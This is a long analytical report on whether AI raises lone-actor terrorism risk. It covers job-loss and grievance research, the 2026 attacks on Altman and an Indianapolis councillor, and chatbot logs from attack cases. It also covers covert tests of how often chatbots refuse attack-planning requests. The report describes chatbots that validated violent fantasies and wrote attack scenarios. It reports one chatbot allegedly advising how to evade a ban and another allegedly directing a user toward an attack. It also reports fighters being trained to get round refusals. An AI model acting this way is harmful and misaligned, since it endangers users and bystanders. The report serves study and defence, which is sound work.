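The strongest evidence that job loss leads to crime comes from Brazil. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (2022), by Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio, links employment records to criminal cases from 2009 to 2017. Some people lose their jobs because of the same behaviour that later gets them arrested, so simply comparing people with and without jobs would be misleading. The study therefore uses mass layoffs, in which a firm dismisses many workers regardless of their conduct, and compares those workers over time with similar people who kept their jobs.

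The probability of committing a crime rose by an average of 23% among the dismissed workers and by 18% among sons who lived with them. Both violent offences and those committed for money increased. The rise came entirely from young workers and those who had not been in their jobs long. AI may displace a different group of workers. Goldman finds that workers aged 35 and older suffer most and that a new job takes about five weeks longer to find (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

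Britto and colleagues also compared workers who had just qualified for unemployment benefit with workers who had just missed the cut-off. These two groups are otherwise very similar, so a difference in crime between them is probably due to the benefit. Eligibility cancelled the whole increase in crime, but only until the payments ran out. The economists conclude that lack of money and psychological stress were the main causes. They didn't measure whether anyone blamed an employer, and people can steal for lack of money without having a grievance.

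The effect on lone attacks could be very different, and even a similar percentage increase would mean few extra attackers. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 1 in 10 million adults carries out a lone attack each year. Goldman's figure of one in 11 workers would mean about 15 million Americans, who would include 1.5 attackers a year at that rate. A 23% increase would add about one attacker every three years. Nobody would notice, because the whole country would have around 25 attackers a year, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by five. If losing a job made people ten times as likely to attack, the same 15 million would add 13 or 14 attackers a year, and the change would soon be obvious. In the multiplication model, both cases raise the share of people with intent, and the Brazilian results can't show which is closer to the truth.

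*Unemployment and Right-wing Extremist Crime* (Falk, Kuhn and Zweimüller, 2011) compared monthly police records with unemployment in the German states during the late 1990s. States had more right-wing crime when they had more unemployment, and the gap in unemployment between east and west accounted for most of the difference in right-wing crime. But most right-wing offences in German police records are propaganda offences, such as displaying a banned symbol, and state averages can't show that unemployed people committed the crimes. *A Statistical Analysis of Crime Against Foreigners in Unified Germany* (Krueger and Pischke, 1997) used smaller areas and found little association between unemployment or wages and attacks on foreigners after controlling for location within the country.

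*Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), by Krueger and Jitka Malečková, compared 129 members of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, all killed in action, with other Lebanese of similar age. The fighters were slightly less likely to be poor (28% against 33%) and more likely to have attended secondary school (47% against 38%). Among countries with similar civil liberties, low income did not predict how many terrorists a country produced. The paper concluded that any link from poverty to terrorism is indirect and probably weak.

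This result may not hold for people who act alone, because a group can choose among its volunteers, while nobody screens a lone actor. *The Quality of Terror* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) presents a theoretical model in which a recession can bring a group more volunteers, while the group picks relatively able and educated people. The poorest and least capable volunteers would then be missing from any list of its fighters. Unemployed and unstable people whom a group would turn away can still attack on their own.

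The records of lone actors fit this explanation. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. About 40% were unemployed at the time of their attack or arrest, roughly half were working, and most of the rest were students. If 8% of comparable people were unemployed, an unemployed person would have been nearly eight times as likely to become a lone-actor terrorist as someone who wasn't. But at the invented base rate of 1 in 10 million, only about one in 2 million unemployed people would do so each year.

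Unemployment may not have caused even this difference. Mental illness or a criminal record can lead to job loss and also make violence more likely, and a person absorbed in planning an attack may stop working. The same explanations could account for the finding on joblessness in *The Base Rate Study*. Testing whether unemployment is a cause would require a study like the one Britto and colleagues did on ordinary criminals, but there are too few lone attackers for that.

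### Machine-breaking in 1830

The Swing Riots provide the best historical test of whether new machines cause violence. From 1830, English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines and burned crops and barns. The machines replaced hand threshing, which had given labourers work through the winter. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used old newspaper advertisements to identify parishes that had the machines, and found that riots were about twice as likely there.

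Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to test the link between machines and riots, because farmers might have bought more machines in places that were already troubled. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, but would not have caused riots by itself. When they looked only at the differences in machine use that soil explained, they still found a link to riots. The link was weaker where labourers could find other work and stronger where the enclosure of common land had already made them poorer.

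This is good evidence that automation can cause unrest. It is less useful for predicting lone attacks, because the rioters acted in crowds with neighbours who shared their complaint, mostly attacked property and killed almost nobody. They also had a practical aim. Veilleux-Lepage cites research finding that machine-breaking delayed the spread of threshing machines in the affected counties, whereas a lone attacker can't stop a company from using software. In both the Brazilian and English results, machines or layoffs caused less trouble where people had another source of income, which is relevant to policy.

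### Harm without a person to blame

Most of this research treats unemployment as the source of the trouble. Veilleux-Lepage casts AI as a broader source of grievance, and criticises terrorism researchers for studying it almost entirely as a tool that attackers might use. He groups the grievances into three domains:

- **Economic order:** lost jobs, wealth that goes to a few companies, and the electricity and water that data centres use in the towns that host them.
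- **State and institutional power:** governments that fail to regulate AI, or that use it for surveillance and war. He also puts fear of human extinction here, because people who hold it may believe that governments will act too late.
- **Social and personal fabric:** the loss of community and identity, including isolation and dependence on chatbots, and direct injuries such as a suicide that a family blames on a chatbot.

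AI could create a grievance, worsen an existing one, or give vague discontent a specific target. For example, a person who already hated large companies might come to hate AI companies most.

The domains share what Veilleux-Lepage calls the accountability gap. A worker dismissed by a manager knows who made the decision. When software rejects a claim for benefits, the engineers who designed it may never have heard of the claimant, the officials who bought it may not know why it rejected the claim, and the clerk who delivers the result may have no power to change it. The claimant has suffered a real harm but can't find anyone who decided on it. Veilleux-Lepage argues that the blame then shifts to whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a local councillor or a building.

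He also argues that AI is spreading faster than institutions can adapt, which he calls the tempo problem. Courts, regulators and welfare systems normally deal with the damage from a new technology, but they take years or decades to adjust. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, while household electricity took decades to spread across the United States. People harmed by AI in the meantime may decide that complaining through the proper channels is useless, a belief he regards as the most consistent precondition for violence.

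If violence usually needs a target whom people hold responsible, harm that nobody in particular decided on might instead lead to resignation more often than to attacks. Veilleux-Lepage's best evidence against this is the destruction of about 90 mobile phone masts in the United Kingdom in 2020, after false rumours spread that 5G signals were causing COVID-19. The attacks show that people can direct their anger at infrastructure, but not that an opaque decision makes anyone angrier than a bad decision by a named official.

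Australia's Robodebt scheme is closer to the kind of decision he has in mind. From 2015 the government used automated calculations to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The response was largely legal and political, and included a class action and a royal commission that reported in 2023. This fits his view that people are less likely to turn to violence when they can get a hearing, even a slow one, though one case can't prove it.

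A more basic objection is that Veilleux-Lepage's framework seems to predict far more violence than has occurred. Hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes, but by his own count fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on a grievance about AI. He answers that these grievances are necessary for such violence but not sufficient. Other processes, which researchers have long studied, turn a small number of aggrieved people towards violence. He considers the framework useful for showing where grievances are concentrated and whom an attacker might target.

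The answer is reasonable, but it removes most of the theory's power to predict who will attack. It also does not establish that AI raises the number of attackers, since a man who blames AI for ruining the world might have blamed a bank or a phone mast ten years earlier and attacked that instead. In that case, AI would change his target without making an attack more likely. Veilleux-Lepage presents his article as theory, drawn mainly from North American and western European cases, and does not test it on representative data.

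Polls about violence are similarly weak evidence of who will commit it. After the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of American voters aged 18 to 29 considered it at least somewhat acceptable. That figure might encourage someone already thinking of attacking an executive, but it represents millions of people, nearly all of whom will never attack anyone.

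### The attacks of April 2026

Two attacks in one week brought anti-AI violence to public attention. At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a data centre in his district less than a week earlier. He and his eight-year-old son were unhurt, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and Mirror Indy (2026) reported that the police violent-crime task force was investigating with FBI help. Those April reports name no suspect and mention no arrest.

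Four days later, prosecutors allege, Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It set fire to the top of a gate at about 3:30 a.m. Prosecutors say the 20-year-old had travelled from Texas to kill Altman and afterwards tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, Courthouse News reports. They also say he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people over a shot allegedly fired towards the same property.

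In a complaint filed on 13 April, the Justice Department (2026) charged Moreno-Gama with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes firebombs, and attempting to damage property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A state judge ordered him held until trial. Both cases were pending as of 8 July, with a preliminary hearing in the state case due on 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

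The defendant's lawyers dispute both the charges and the motive. They called the case a property crime at best, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge who kept him in custody accepted that he might have been seriously ill, but also pointed to his lengthy preparation. A person can be both ill and sincerely afraid of AI, so a diagnosis would not by itself explain why he chose this target.

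It is also unclear whether he acted alone. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call may be insignificant, and even if she helped him, some definitions of a lone actor allow for one or two helpers.

Neither attack is a good example of the displacement pathway. Moreno-Gama's online writings warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction, and the note at Gibson's house was about a building. A third case that month involved a worker's grievance. Federal prosecutors allege that a man employed at a warehouse in Ontario, California, burned it down while complaining about his pay, causing an estimated $500 million in damage. He still had a job and did not mention AI. Veilleux-Lepage includes the case because a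 worker who blamed automation would have the same access to a workplace. The case shows how much damage one employee can do, but not whether AI will motivate more employees to do it.

### Criticism of AI and extremism

Local officials have since reported more threats. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against officials and arrests of residents at public meetings across the United States. An arrest at a meeting is a poor measure of danger, since the resident may only have refused to stop speaking. Counting such arrests together with shootings as anti-AI incidents would make the protest movement look more violent than it is.

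Opposing data centres, objecting to automation and calling for stricter safety rules are legitimate political positions that many people hold. Veilleux-Lepage argues that if governments or companies treat these people as potential extremists, this will confirm the belief he considers most dangerous, that ordinary politics is closed to them. He draws on research into protests against nuclear power, where governments that negotiated early avoided the worst escalation and those that dismissed or repressed the protesters faced more radical opposition.

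Michael Varga, a former counterintelligence officer, makes the same distinction in HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*. He thinks the authorities should become concerned when opposition to a policy turns into hostility towards particular people or places. He also calls anti-AI violence an "emerging grievance ecosystem", but two attacks are limited evidence for such a large claim, and he has developed a commercial system for detecting threats of this general kind. His distinction is still sensible, because the Indianapolis neighbourhood group that opposed the data centre condemned the shooting at once, and a watch list based on opinions about data centres would have included all its members.

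Lawful opposition to data centres has often worked. Opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of projects between March and June 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks them. More than 500 towns now restrict construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*, so the lawful channels that Veilleux-Lepage worries about are at least partly open. But some councils have responded to the threats by ending public comment at their meetings, which removes one way for residents to object peacefully.

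## Case reports of attackers who used chatbots

Unlike statistics on jobs and crime, chat records can sometimes show how an individual attacker used AI, because a company may keep both the person's questions and the chatbot's answers. Since the start of 2025, investigators have found such records after several attacks in Europe and North America.

A chatbot may give an attacker abilities they would otherwise have lacked. It may give them confidence by making a plan look workable, or validation by approving of their wish to hurt people. Or it may offer only convenience, by answering in seconds what a search engine would have answered in minutes. In the multiplication model, new abilities raise the share of attempts that succeed, while confidence and validation raise the share of people who intend or attempt an attack. Convenience does little except shorten preparation.

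### Counting the cases

ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, collects plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI. It focuses on operational use, meaning help with preparing an attack, and leaves aside propaganda, which many extremists already make with AI. The public may learn little about how AI was used in a case. In the paper's opening example, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the "potential planning" but did not release details.

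Renard and his colleagues found about a dozen cases in nearly two years, but they give two totals. They write that ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots since the beginning of 2025, and then that they analyse twelve violent plots supported by chatbots. Their introduction doesn't explain the difference. They don't give a start date for the second total or say that it includes only plots with an extremist motive, so the twelfth plot could be an older one or one without an ideology. "At least eleven" is also compatible with twelve.

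Other researchers have counted more cases. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with online platforms, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. This tracker also includes mass violence without an extremist motive, which probably explains much of the difference between the counts.

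Seventy deaths in 30 cases is more than two per case, well above the average of 0.62 for lone attacks in the research that Schuurman and colleagues cite. This doesn't show that AI made the attacks deadlier, because chatbot use is more likely to come to light when people die. Police search a killer's phone more thoroughly than that of someone who hurt nobody, and relatives of the dead are more likely to sue and bring the chats into court. The deaths also include people whom an attacker with a gun would probably have killed without a chatbot.

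Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, about half of them foiled or failed, with six people killed, according to Lorne Cook's *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026). ICCT's twelve plots equal about a quarter of that total, but they were spread over two continents and a longer period, so the share of plots with publicly known chatbot use is lower. The true share is probably higher than the known one, since police don't have to publish what they find on a phone.

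European security services had not reported a sudden rise in the threat either. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found national threat assessments broadly stable compared with the previous year. But most of those reports came out in 2025, too early to reflect much of what attackers have done with chatbots since.

### Four attacks in 2025

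On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police announced a week later that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing the attack. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

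OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the chatbot had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. The chat records show that Livelsberger used ChatGPT, but he had spent most of his adult life in the army and was better placed than most people to find and understand the same material elsewhere. The chatbot most likely just made the information more convenient to get. Any help he received did not make him an effective bomber, since the attack did little damage beyond the vehicle.

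On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. In his writings and recordings, he expressed the belief that nobody should have children. In a later criminal complaint, the FBI described records of Bartkus using an AI chat application to look up information about explosives.

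The same complaint accused another man, Daniel Park, of sending Bartkus large quantities of a chemical for the bomb and staying with him for about two weeks, during which the two experimented in a garage. Park died in custody in June 2025, before any trial could test the allegations. If they are accurate, Bartkus had a human helper who provided materials and company that a chatbot could not. AI may have added some to Bartkus's ability, because he had no known professional training. The public record doesn't show whether the chatbot's answers improved the bomb, or whether he had learned the same things from Park or from websites.

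A shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 killed two people and injured six. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student there, with murder. The court file includes his conversations with ChatGPT. On the day of the shooting, according to those records, he asked how the country would react to an attack at the university and when the student union was busy. He also asked about a gun. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the case. The company responded that ChatGPT had given factual replies that were widely available elsewhere and had not encouraged anything illegal.

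Ikner had other sources for most of this. He studied on the campus, and the local sheriff said that the gun had belonged to Ikner's stepmother, a deputy, and that Ikner had trained with the sheriff's office. His question about how the country would react may matter more than the practical ones. If he wanted attention, an answer predicting that he would get it could have given him more confidence to go ahead, even if it was accurate. A filter that checks only for instructions would probably miss such an answer.

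A knife attack at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 needed even less technical help. A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls, all of whom survived. DW reported that he wrote his manifesto with ChatGPT's help. He allegedly shared it in WhatsApp groups and recorded the attack on Snapchat. According to Cook, the boy wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". An EU document on nihilistic violence records no political motive for the attack.

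ChatGPT could not have made the Pirkkala attacker much more capable, since he already had the abilities he needed. Help with writing is mostly a convenience, though a fluent manifesto may have mattered to someone seeking an audience. The European Union's counter-terrorism coordinator, Bartjan Wegter, describes such violence as a way of gaining status in online communities. A chatbot that turns a boy's scattered thoughts into a statement might make the act feel more important to him. No published evidence shows that this happened in Pirkkala.

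### Tumbler Ridge

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, has produced the most detailed public record of an attacker's use of a chatbot. Canadian authorities have established the main events. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then shot dead five students and a teacher at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and wounded more than two dozen other people, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). She killed herself at the school.

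OpenAI has also acknowledged that it knew about her before the attack. In June 2025, eight months earlier, it closed her account over conversations about gun violence and an idea for bombing a shopping centre. Employees trained to look for threats had seen the conversations and suggested telling the Canadian police, but the company did not. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for this in April 2026.

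What happened inside the company is less clear. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the police. OpenAI responds that its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting law enforcement. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards, including how it assesses threats.

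Most of the other details come from lawsuits. Survivors, relatives of the dead and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (2026) reported 37 claims by September 2026. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that the province's premier said that month that the company had walked away from mediation. ABC News' *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026) describes an amended complaint that the plaintiffs filed in a federal court in California on 8 December, which quotes from some of Van Rootselaar's 29,000 messages with ChatGPT.

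According to the complaint, she began in December 2024, when she was 17, with fantasies of torturing and killing imaginary characters. She uploaded photographs of cuts she had made on her arms. In May 2025 ChatGPT wrote her a story in which she carried out a shooting at a local shopping mall. In the conversations that led to the ban, she wrote that she wanted to kill more people than the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. ChatGPT at first refused to help, then wrote a minute-by-minute account of the attack she had suggested.

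The ban kept her off ChatGPT for two days at most. The plaintiffs say she then signed in with a second account, opened more than a year earlier, and told ChatGPT why she had lost the first one. They allege that it advised her on how to avoid another ban. Later she told it that she owned many guns and was planning a "mass casualty" event, and asked how likely she was to commit murder. It replied that forensic clinicians would see signs of very high risk in the traits she described. It also allegedly helped her with making a firearm part and, on the day of the attack, answered questions about the timing of a school shooting.

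In a motion to dismiss the lawsuits, filed on 7 December, OpenAI argued that these extracts are misleading because the plaintiffs quoted selectively, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI says the chatbot refused over 1,800 of her requests and directed her to professional help over 500 times. It also denies that updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to get, and points out that she complained to the chatbot about those updates.

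The two sides' numbers don show how often ChatGPT refused when Van Rootselaar asked about violence, because nobody has published how many of her messages concerned violence. Overall, it refused about 6% of her messages if she wrote all 29,000, or about 12% if that total includes its replies and she wrote roughly half. A large number of refusals also means that she kept asking. The plaintiffs allege that she could often get an answer by trying again. If so, a refusal delayed her but didn't stop her.

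The available evidence suggests that the chatbot most plausibly contributed by validating the attacker's fantasies. She could discuss them with it at any hour for more than a year, and the plaintiffs argue that they fed "fixations" offline and led to active planning. The chatbot seems to have mattered less to her ability to carry out the attack, since she used guns and knew the school as a former student. The alleged help with a gun part could be an exception, but no published evidence shows that she used the part in the attack or that it increased the number of victims.

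Even the case for validation depends on what she would have done without ChatGPT. People around her had reasons for concern unrelated to it. Police had visited the family home several times over her mental health, and had once seized firearms there and later returned them to their owner. After the attack, the gaming platform Roblox removed an account on which she had made a simulation of a mass shooting in a mall. Someone this preoccupied with violence would probably have written about it somewhere, even without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT replied to what she wrote, which a notebook could not have done, and a human friend might have become frightened and told somebody.

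The courts may not resolve this question. OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. If a judge agrees, claims that depend on that duty could fail even if every quotation is accurate. The public may still learn more, because a judge has refused to keep the conversations fully sealed and has allowed only narrow redactions. A complete record would at least show how the conversations changed over time and whether her plans appeared before or after the chatbot's most encouraging replies.

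### Chatbots that seemed to feed the motive

The earliest well-documented case predates ChatGPT. On 25 December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he had come to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on Replika, an app that offers AI friends and partners. He believed he was in a relationship with it. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he asked whether he could succeed even if the Queen was at Windsor, it answered, "Yes, you can do it" (The Algemeiner, *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals*, 2025).

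Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and other charges, so a court has examined these facts. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital, after finding that he had lost touch with reality by the time of the attack. Chail wanted revenge for a massacre of Indians by British troops in 1919. Months before he started using the chatbot, he had applied for security and military jobs that could bring him close to the royal family. Replika therefore didn't give him the idea. It seems to have given him validation and some confidence in his last weeks of preparation, when another person might have tried to talk him out of it.

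The supportive design of companion apps may be enough to cause this problem. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) draws on discussions with people who work in trust and safety, the part of a technology company that deals with abuse. One of them described chatbots that had encouraged users towards an attack simply because they were built to be supportive, with replies like "Follow your dreams". This is a practitioner's recollection without named cases, but it closely matches Chail's case.

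The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas contains a more extreme allegation. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as shopping and writing. He died by suicide that October. In March 2026 his father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had presented itself as conscious and in love with his son and had persuaded him that federal agents were watching him. According to the complaint, Gemini sent him, armed with knives, to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot and to cause an accident that would leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he hurt nobody else.

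Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Google has the full conversation, as OpenAI does in the Tumbler Ridge case, while the public has mainly the passages that the family's lawyers chose. Gavalas may also have been developing a mental illness that would have centered on something else if he had not used Gemini.

If the complaint is accurate, though, Gavalas, unlike Chail, had no known grievance or plan before the conversations began, and the chatbot provided the enemy, the target and the reason to act. It would then have added to the number of people who intend an attack, rather than encouraging someone who already did. The chatbot gave him no useful ability, since it sent him after a truck that apparently didn't exist, but a poorly planned attack based on a delusion could still kill bystanders.

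One contested lawsuit can't show how common this is. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, attracted wide attention when he warned that chatbots might radicalise people. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, then examined the evidence for his warning, partly because it could influence policy. Chail and Gavalas each had, or allegedly had, what they took to be a romantic relationship with a chatbot while losing touch with reality. The chatbots did not convert either man to an organised extremist ideology.

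### Testimony from former members of Boko Haram

Most of the attackers in the cases above are dead or silent on the advice of lawyers. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, obtained rare testimony from people who used AI in an armed campaign or saw others do so. Her report, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, came out on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

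It took Juelich years to gain this access. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says that she has worked on the group for almost a decade and that people are usually reluctant to talk about the subject. She held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026).

The former members described AI use before, during and after attacks. They said that both main factions had consulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek about weapons, explosives, tactics and what had gone wrong in earlier operations. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign jihadists held training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for some 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. They brought laptops and taught commanders how to get round refusals.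 Specialist units managed paid accounts on several platforms, and ordinary fighters generally had to submit their questions through these units.

Some interviewees reported practical gains. One said that the group's bombs had become more powerful. Another recalled an operation in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said that the group had learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. If these accounts are right, AI made the factions somewhat more capable, as well as making their work more convenient. But Juelich did not measure how much AI improved their capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack they could not otherwise have carried out.

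The advice could also be dangerous to follow. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes motorcycle training based on AI advice in which 18 fighters died and eight succeeded. An armed group can survive such losses and keep what it has learned, but a lone actor usually can't. This is one reason to expect the same chatbot to help an individual less than a group.

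Juelich's findings rest on interviews, without the chat records that police have in the American cases, and former members may misremember, exaggerate or repeat what others told them. She interviewed many of them more than once, which gave her a chance to notice inconsistencies. Her access depended on trust, so the 27 interviewees are not a random sample of the movement. Still, several people from rival factions described similar practices, which makes it hard to dismiss the whole account as boasting.

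The Boko Haram users in the study could get past refusals partly because they had trainers, several accounts and time. A novice acting alone would lack most of these, but some of that help is now available online. Two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, told DW that extremists on the messaging app Telegram share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. An Islamic State media outlet has also published guidance on using AI.

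Chatbots may be taking over the role of the Islamic State operatives, known as virtual planners, who coached attackers in other countries through messaging apps in the 2010s. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that some lone actors have moved to AI for that support, though he does not think AI has replaced humans. A chatbot has no purpose like that of a virtual planner, who wanted the attack to happen and could adapt when a recruit hesitated, but people can use one without being found by a recruiter.

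### Problems in learning from cases

None of these cases shows what the attacker would have done without AI. Investigators can sometimes narrow the possibilities, for instance by checking whether a suspect had already found the same information elsewhere or had a plan before the first relevant chat. Chail's job applications are useful evidence of this kind. Most of the other cases have no comparable public timeline.

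An attacker's use of a chatbot is also unsurprising. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58% of American adults under 30 said they had used ChatGPT. If young attackers resembled other people their age, 58% of them would have used it even if it had no effect on violence. Some would have asked it about their plans, as earlier attackers typed such questions into search engines. The number of such cases will therefore rise as chatbots replace search engines, even if attacks become no more common or deadly.

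To test whether AI has made lone actors much more capable, it is better to look at their methods than to count cases. If it had, some of them should be doing things that untrained individuals could not do before. The attackers described here used guns, knives, a crossbow and vehicle bombs, all of which lone actors had used before chatbots existed. This fits the expectation in the CSIS brief that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The attackers' methods are weaker evidence about the effect of validation by chatbots, which could lead more people to attack without changing how they do it.

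In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin make the stronger claim that generative AI helps with reconnaissance by allowing research on targets and methods at a level that conventional search engines could not offer. The known cases barely test this, because Ikner and Van Rootselaar attacked places they already knew. An attack on a distant, well-protected site by someone with no connection to it would be a better test.

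The available cases are a skewed sample. Police publish what helps an investigation or warns the public, lawyers quote what helps their client, and AI companies emphasize the times their chatbots refused to help. A person who gave up on an attack after a chatbot refused to help, or persuaded them to call a crisis line, would leave no crime to investigate. These missing cases could be rare or common, so a list of attackers can't show whether chatbots have encouraged more people than they have deterred.

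Later accounts of a case can overstate the evidence. The study that The Algemeiner reported on states that a man accused of starting a deadly fire in California in January 2025 used ChatGPT to plan the arson. But according to the federal complaint against him, he had ChatGPT make a picture of a burning forest months before the fire, and just after the fire began he asked it whether a person is at fault for a fire started by a cigarette. Neither use was planning, though the picture may be relevant to his state of mind and the question to his guilt.

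## Covert tests of whether chatbots help plan attacks

Case reports leave out people whom a chatbot refused to help. In a covert test, investigators pose as would-be attackers, choose the questions and keep every reply, so they can count refusals as well as answers. Three such tests together cover most of the well-known chatbots.

### How often chatbots refuse

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, and CNN tested ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Researchers opened accounts posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. They used 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios reflected real attacks in the United States and Europe, including school shootings and knife attacks, according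 to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, for instance by suggesting places to attack or weapons to use. My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. The count of eight does not distinguish a chatbot that helped 51% of the time from one that helped every time.

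Many of the questions would have been harmless on their own. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reproduces a refusal in which the chatbot listed the user's earlier questions. The user had asked, in turn, about revenge on bullies, school stabbings, a map of a particular school, and where to buy knives in the same city. A parent or a cook might ask one of the last two questions, so the chatbot had to connect the questions to recognise the danger. DeepSeek, by contrast, ended a conversation about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" That remark gives no technical help, but someone who wants approval might take it as encouragement.

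Tech Against Terrorism, which also keeps the tracker of more than 30 real cases, tested more models on a wider range of requests. Its director, Adam Hadley (2026), describes the test in *Guardrails Under Test*. His team listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI and wrote prompts for 26 of them. They sent the prompts to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed (available only through the developer's own service), and graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model. Each prompt was a single question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

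The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15% they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, which Hadley calls hedged compliance. Checking only the first sentence of each response would have miscounted these as refusals. The team judged that about a third of all responses, and so most of those that weren't outright refusals, gave usable help beyond what an ordinary web search would find.

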